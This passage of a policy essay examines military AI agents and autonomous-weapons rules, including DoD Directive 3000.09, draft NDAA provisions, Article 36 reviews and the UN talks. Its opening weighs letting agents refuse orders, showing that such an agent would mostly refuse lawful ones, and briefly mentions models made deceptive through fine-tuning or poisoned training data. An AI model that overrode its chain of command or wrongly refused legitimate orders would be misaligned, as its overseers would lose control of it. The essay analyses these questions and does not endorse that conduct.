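1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 per cent

If one operator and an obedient agent can do the same work, the chance of a refusal is 5 per cent. Real refusals are not independent, and most of the soldiers at My Lai did not refuse. But even one refusal can delay a crime or produce a witness. Gubrud warned in 1997 that a fully automated war machine would start without resistance.

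However, whether an order is lawful often depends on facts the agent does not have. "Destroy the house at the crossroads" may be an order for a lawful attack on a command post or for the murder of a family. An enemy could also plant a false report that the house is a school to make the agent refuse a lawful order.

If unlawful orders are rare, even a fairly accurate agent would refuse mostly lawful ones. Suppose 10 of 10,000 orders are unlawful, and the agent refuses nine of those and 2 per cent of the lawful ones. Only nine of its about 209 refusals would be correct. Officers would soon learn to override its refusals, probably including the nine correct ones. A wrong refusal could also get a platoon killed, and nobody could court-martial the agent for it.

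It also matters who writes the rule. If the supplier writes it into the model during training, the company's view of the law becomes part of the chain of command, which is what the Pentagon objected to. If the government writes it, the rule protects least against crimes ordered by senior leaders, because leaders who control the model can have it retrained. They would still need engineers to retrain it, and the engineers might refuse.

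The case for letting an agent refuse orders is much stronger if it can refuse only those that are unlawful on their face, such as "shoot the prisoners". The agent would stop and refer the order to a legal officer outside the commander's direct control. It would not sabotage anything or pursue its own alternative. The government would publish the rule, and testers would check that the agent follows it when given both lawful and unlawful orders. This seems compatible with the June memorandum, which defines the chain of command as serving a "lawful objective" and allows changes that the government knows about and approves.

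Even this narrow rule could fail once an agent splits an order into parts. Suppose a commander tells a planning agent to kill everyone who leaves a town. The planning agent has one agent list the vehicles on the road, another predict where they will be in ten minutes, and a third send drones to those places. None of these tasks looks unlawful by itself. Only the planning agent receives the whole order, so it would have to check the order before handing out any of the parts.

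## Where military rules draw the line

When several agents divide up an order, there may be no single agent that looks like a weapon. This is a problem for the rules on autonomous weapons, which apply to systems that both select and attack targets, because an agent might only select them.

Most military rules depend on what a system does and what a person still has to do. Few depend on whether the system is narrow or general, so a lawyer can classify a weapon without deciding whether the model inside it counts as general AI. This helps because people disagree about what general AI is but can usually agree on whether someone approved an attack.

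### The US definitions

The best-known rules of this kind are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which updated a policy from 2012. It defines three terms:

- An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator".
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but its operator can step in and stop an attack before it causes unacceptable damage.
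- A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

A specific target group is something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not a type of tank. An operator who tells a drone to attack the six tanks on a certain ridge has selected the targets, but if the instruction is to attack any tank of that model, the drone selects them.

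None of these definitions depends on AI. A munition with a simple radar seeker and a drone run by a language model are both autonomous weapons if they choose their own targets.

The directive requires weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, although officials often say it does. In 2021 an Army colonel who worked on defences against drones said that Pentagon policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, said the colonel was "simply wrong". After the revision, a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* made the same mistake, citing the directive as maintaining that a human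 operator "has always been in the loop".

### Review by senior officials

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before troops receive the weapon, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition.

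At the first review, officials check that the design allows for human judgement and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. They also check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intends or, if it can't, will stop or request the operator's input. At the second review, they look for evidence from realistic tests that include enemy countermeasures. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unwanted behaviour.

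Several kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire at equipment and not at people
- supervised weapons that defend deployed drones in the same way
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming.

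The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. A measure in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about each waiver, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, confirmed before the 2023 revision that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The policy was then about ten years old. Few such weapons may have reached the review stage, or the exemptions may have covered them. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

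Horowitz also told reporters that the directive bans no particular weapon and does not cover early research, according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) accepts that the directive shows the department is serious about having a process, but calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

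### A munition, a gun and an agent

We can apply the definitions to three systems: the munition that dives on radars, a ship's gun like Phalanx, and an agent that nominates targets for an officer to approve.

| System and use | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Homing munition sent to attack any radar that transmits in an area | Autonomous | Yes |
| The same munition fired at one radar that an officer has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
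| Ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles while a sailor watches | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if it defends a crewed ship |
| Agent that nominates targets for an officer | Not a weapon system, or part of a semi-autonomous one | No |

The munition appears twice because its category depends on how people use it. A munition that finds its target after launch can still be semi-autonomous if its users follow tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will meet only the target they picked. The directive does not set a minimum probability. Suppose other radars lie at random, with one per 100 square kilometres on average. The chance that a search circle with a radius of r kilometres contains none of them is

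e^(−πr²/100)

This is about 88 per cent for a radius of 2 kilometres and 4 per cent for a radius of 10 kilometres. Use at the smaller radius is arguably semi-autonomous and use at the larger one clearly is not, but the directive does not say where between them the category changes. Classifying weapons by function therefore also produces a vague boundary, although an army could settle this boundary by choosing a number.

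The gun is autonomous but understandably exempt, because missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot and few civilian objects fly at a warship at that speed. But the exemption depends on a weapon's purpose, not its record. The Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, yet it seems to qualify when its crew supervises it in defence of a base.

The agent is harder to classify. The directive covers only weapon systems, so the Pentagon could treat an agent on a headquarters server as ordinary planning software. If the same agent were part of a drone's control station, it might belong to a semi-autonomous weapon, because the directive lists "cuing potential targets to operators" as a function of such weapons. The agent would then have to meet the directive's standards for testing and clear displays, but neither classification would require senior review.

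In the hypothetical case about responsibility, the officer who approved the strike on the convoy of families had 90 seconds to decide, based on one line of text. The directive defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target" or a specific group for attack. This reasonably describes what the agent did, even though the officer officially selected the target.

If officers approved every target the software nominated, the army would strike the same targets as an autonomous weapon running that software, but only the autonomous weapon would need approval from three senior officials. The officer's power to refuse matters most in the rare case where the officer notices something wrong. It is a safeguard only when the officer has the time and information to notice, but the directive puts the agent in the same category even when the officer has neither.

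Some systems fall outside the directive simply because it excludes their whole category. It excludes mines, although a contact mine explodes with no person involved. It also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so the hacking agents that the US Army wants would not be covered, however broad their abilities.

### How breadth comes back in

Classification by function works well for the gun and the munition. They can do almost nothing beyond their main function, so a lawyer can classify them without considering other uses. For a weapon built around a general-purpose model, the model's range of abilities hardly affects the weapon's category, but it makes the conditions for approval much harder to meet.

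The directive applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses. This requirement suits a narrow system. An army can still define one use for a broad model and test the model for that use, but the test covers little of what the model can do. The directive also calls for technologies that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, which no large trained network fully allows.

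Deciding when a modified weapon needs another review is also difficult. A previously approved weapon needs one if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones. Replacing a language model with its successor changes billions of weights, yet the weapon may behave almost identically. But fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples could change its behavior well outside the subject of the training. The size of the technical change is therefore a poor guide, and the department would have to test the weapon before deciding whether to review it again.

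The condition about reprogramming has a similar weakness. A programmer can correct a faulty rule in an hour, but correcting a trained model may require retraining it, and nobody can be sure the correction will affect only the fault.

### The September deadline

The White House's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is the latest outsiders can check. An unpublished version may exist, since the memorandum orders the department to issue the update but does not mention publishing it.

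A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter that a rushed update could weaken testing. Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on US troops by autonomous weapons and attacks caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support software. He also raised the risk that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, in the hope that the ally would expel US forces from its bases.

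Both armed services committees in Congress have drafted their own instructions. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would extend the Pentagon's policies to systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force, with rules for approval, testing and human involvement that depend on the risk. This would cover the agent that nominates targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called it a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Clark pointed out that many specialists used to work out which targets to attack and with what, checking one another's work, whereas planners now ask software to do it.

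The Senate committee's version gives more detail on human judgement. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that it would require systems to allow supervision, intervention and manual control, and to record the data and logic behind each target selection. The Senate version would also write the directive's review process into law, so that a defense secretary could not remove it by rewriting a policy, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational test office would check the systems, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Neither version can become law until the House and Senate agree on a single text.

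"Materially influence" is vague. A weather forecast influences a strike, and so does a program that allocates fuel among aircraft. But a vague boundary is less of a problem for rules that depend on the risk than for the directive. Under risk-based rules, a system just inside the boundary might need only a short check, whereas under the directive, an autonomous weapon without an exemption needs approval from three senior officials.

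### Tightening the definitions

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, recommends keeping the directive's categories and clarifying how they apply to newer systems. Officials, companies and members of Congress already use these terms and will argue less if they agree on what the terms mean.

The article's best example is a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could be 10 kilometres from where the scout saw it, so the search would cover up to 314 square kilometres. If the drones cannot tell those tanks from others of the same model, they are in effect attacking a type of tank, which an operator may not treat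 as a specific target group. The Pentagon could solve much of this problem by requiring the swarm to keep the formation under continuous observation or ask the operator again.

The directive's glossary excludes general classes, so "any armoured vehicle" does not qualify as a target group. Just Security is therefore less convincing where it leaves open how broad a target group may be.

A bigger difficulty is that some weapons can do more than their users let them do. Anduril's Altius drones can find, track and attack a target by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator made the final decision. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. The directive follows the same principle, exempting a semi-autonomous weapon if nobody intends it to have an autonomous mode. This is workable when an autonomous mode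 is a setting somebody must switch on and record. It is less safe with a general-purpose model, which may have abilities that nobody intended or has found.

Better definitions of weapons would also do little about an agent that advises a commander. Just Security notes that it is unclear where AI agents that plan operations belong in the Pentagon's categories, and asks the department to decide, but does not propose an answer.

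### Treating the kill chain as a weapon

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software directing many drones increasingly makes the decision to strike, and that this software should count as an autonomous weapon if it can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence for this view. Drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and a typical mission needs three to six people per small drone. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and coordinates them through Delta, a system that began in 2016 as a digital map drawn by volunteers. CSIS expects armies to hand more of this work to software because human operators cannot process so much data or decide fast enough. Reviewing each drone separately would miss the program that chooses targets for all of them.

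The proposal is also consistent with the directive, which defines autonomy by what a system does, not by its physical form. But its scope is unclear because the paper describes it in two ways. The formal definition covers software that can select and attack targets without a person, which excludes an agent whose nominations need approval. Elsewhere the paper includes any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would cover the target-nominating agent, but also one that schedules fuel deliveries, since aircraft need fuel to attack.

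The formal definition also depends on what the software is "capable of" doing, which is stricter than asking what its users intend. An army could not avoid review simply by promising to keep a person involved. However, it is hard to establish what an opaque general-purpose model is capable of. A model that can write code might become capable of attacking once it has access to a drone's controls, so reviewers would have to examine the systems the model is connected to as well as the model itself.

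CSIS also wants the United States to experiment with autonomy quickly, and fears that Russia is learning faster. This experimentation would slow if senior officials had to review every large targeting program, and review it again whenever its missions or algorithms changed substantially. Unless the department had many more testers, it would probably respond with broad approvals or frequent waivers.

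### Naming the system and the use

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make a more radical suggestion in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They want researchers and officials to stop debating and regulating "AI" as such and instead name the type of system and its use, because an objection to one system may not apply to another.

A single rule for "military AI" would have to be either very long or very vague to cover the different concerns that even two intelligence products raise. Clearview AI's product matches faces against billions of photographs collected from the internet. The obvious concerns are whether the company obtained the photographs lawfully and how often the product names the wrong person. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines satellite images, radar, text and other data, and lets users ask questions in ordinary language. Here a lawyer might worry more about how the product combines conflicting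 sources.

Wood and colleagues borrow Paul Scharre's comparison of AI to electricity, another general-purpose technology. Governments have separate rules for kettles, hospital equipment and electric fences. Regulating AI the same way makes it unnecessary to decide whether a product is narrow or general, which is the proposal's main strength.

The approach works less well for a model whose uses are not fixed in advance. A staff officer can type one sentence and turn a program that summarises reports into one that ranks targets. The approach is already hard to apply to MetaConstellation, which contains several kinds of AI and lets users ask it almost anything. Wood and colleagues accept that the system alone is rarely enough to judge whether its use is permissible, and that context usually matters more, but they leave the analysis of systems in context to other work.

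An army could adapt the proposal by approving specific pairs of models and uses and forbidding every pair not on the list. "This version may summarise patrol reports" would be one entry, and "this version may rank targets" another. With three models and 40 uses, the list would have 120 entries. If each supplier released a new version every two months, staff would have to recheck 720 entries a year. They could keep most checks short and do thorough ones only for uses that can get someone killed.

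Some faults are in the model rather than in a particular use of it. If fine-tuning has made a model deceptive, or an enemy has tampered with its training data, the fault may appear in supply planning, translation and targeting at once. Reviewers might miss it in each of forty separate approvals. The proposal is good advice on what people may do with a model, but an army also needs some checks on the model itself, much as the EU places duties on makers of general-purpose models however their customers use them.

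### Legal reviews and changes of use

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine beforehand whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects.

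The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, but the Department of Defense requires a legal review whenever it buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Most countries have joined, though only a minority of them are known to carry out regular reviews, and Article 36 of the protocol does not require them to publish the results.

A review covers the weapon's normal, expected use. According to the Red Cross commentary on the protocol, a state need not foresee every possible misuse, since people can use almost any weapon unlawfully. This limit is sensible for a shell, but a general-purpose model has no single normal use, so the lawyers have to rely on whatever uses the army describes to them.

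Article 36 may not have required any review of the agent that warned patrols about vehicles on the road, because a warning to one's own troops is hardly a weapon or a means of warfare. But if 30 per cent of its warnings are false and headquarters starts to use them as a list of 50 targets, about 15 of the targets will be wrong. A lawyer would then want to know how officers check the list before an attack, which did not matter when the agent only warned patrols.

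The law may not require a review of the new use, since nobody has acquired or modified anything. But Article 36 also covers new methods of warfare, and choosing targets from the output of such an agent could reasonably count as one. States disagree about how far the duty extends to software that only supports human decisions. To be safe, an army could review the agent anyway as soon as its output began to feed a list of targets. Ordinary software could block that connection until a lawyer approved it, although an officer could still copy the list by hand.

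Lawyers cannot review every note that an agent writes for itself, but they can review limits on what those notes may change. In the convoy case, a legal review could have approved the agent on condition that its confidence threshold stayed at 90 per cent. That condition would have covered every note in advance.

### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2013, its members agreed to hold the first discussions, and in 2016 they set up a group of government experts. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* (2023) called for a binding treaty by 2026.

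That will not happen in these talks. The convention's review conference in November 2026 gave them a mandate until 2028. Members decide by consensus, so one government can block a treaty that nearly all the others want.

The experts' draft text takes much the same approach as the US directive. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention, regardless of how general its software is. Because the text refers to a combination of weapons and technological components, it may more easily cover the software that directs a drone. It would still probably not cover an agent that only nominates targets.

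The draft's requirement for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" looks like a compromise. The United States has long preferred "judgment", which a commander can exercise before launching a weapon that then acts alone. Many supporters of a treaty prefer "control", which suggests that someone can still affect what the weapon does. "Context-appropriate" allows less supervision of a ship's gun than of a drone over a town. The phrase may make a deal easier to reach, but governments could sign it and still disagree about the homing munition.

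Campaigners count more than 120 states that support a binding treaty, with Austria and Mexico among the most active. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second ban would address opacity directly. Treaty supporters also argue that national policies are too easy to change. The US directive is a fair example, since one presidential memorandum ordered it rewritten within 90 days.

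The United States, Russia, India and Israel have resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Opponents argue that the existing law of war already forbids indiscriminate attacks by any weapon, that a treaty would be premature while the technology is changing, and that more precise weapons could save civilians. They are right about what the law forbids, but that does not settle how much a commander must know about an opaque weapon before using it, and supporters have a good case for putting that requirement in a treaty.

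More states support discussing the problem than support a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They could then outvote opponents, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

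### American and Chinese statements

The United States has consistently promised human judgement, but not human control of each attack. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that "appropriate" was a deliberately flexible word, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation. The official who told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions" was therefore promising more than the directive requires, unless deciding to launch a weapon that picks its own targets counts as being in the loop.

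China's public statements put more weight on human control than America's do, although the White House, in its June memorandum, accuses America's competitors of using AI and autonomous technology with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. In a 2021 paper on military AI, the Chinese government called on states to keep weapons under human control.

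China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon makes its proposed ban much narrower than it sounds. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China listed five characteristics of such a weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its operation, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns from its surroundings in a way that expands its abilities beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, an army could avoid the ban by adding a way to stop the weapon.

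The last characteristic in China's definition is unusual because it refers to a system's growing range of abilities, which the American definitions leave out. It would describe some agents fairly well. But it applies only to a weapon that also meets the other four conditions, so an agent that gains new abilities but only recommends targets would be acceptable under China's definition too.

The two governments' clearest shared statement came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Because the statement reserves that decision for humans, it applies to any machine, simple or complex, and does not depend on the distinction between narrow and general AI. It does not cover software that analyses warnings of an attack or drafts the options a president chooses from.
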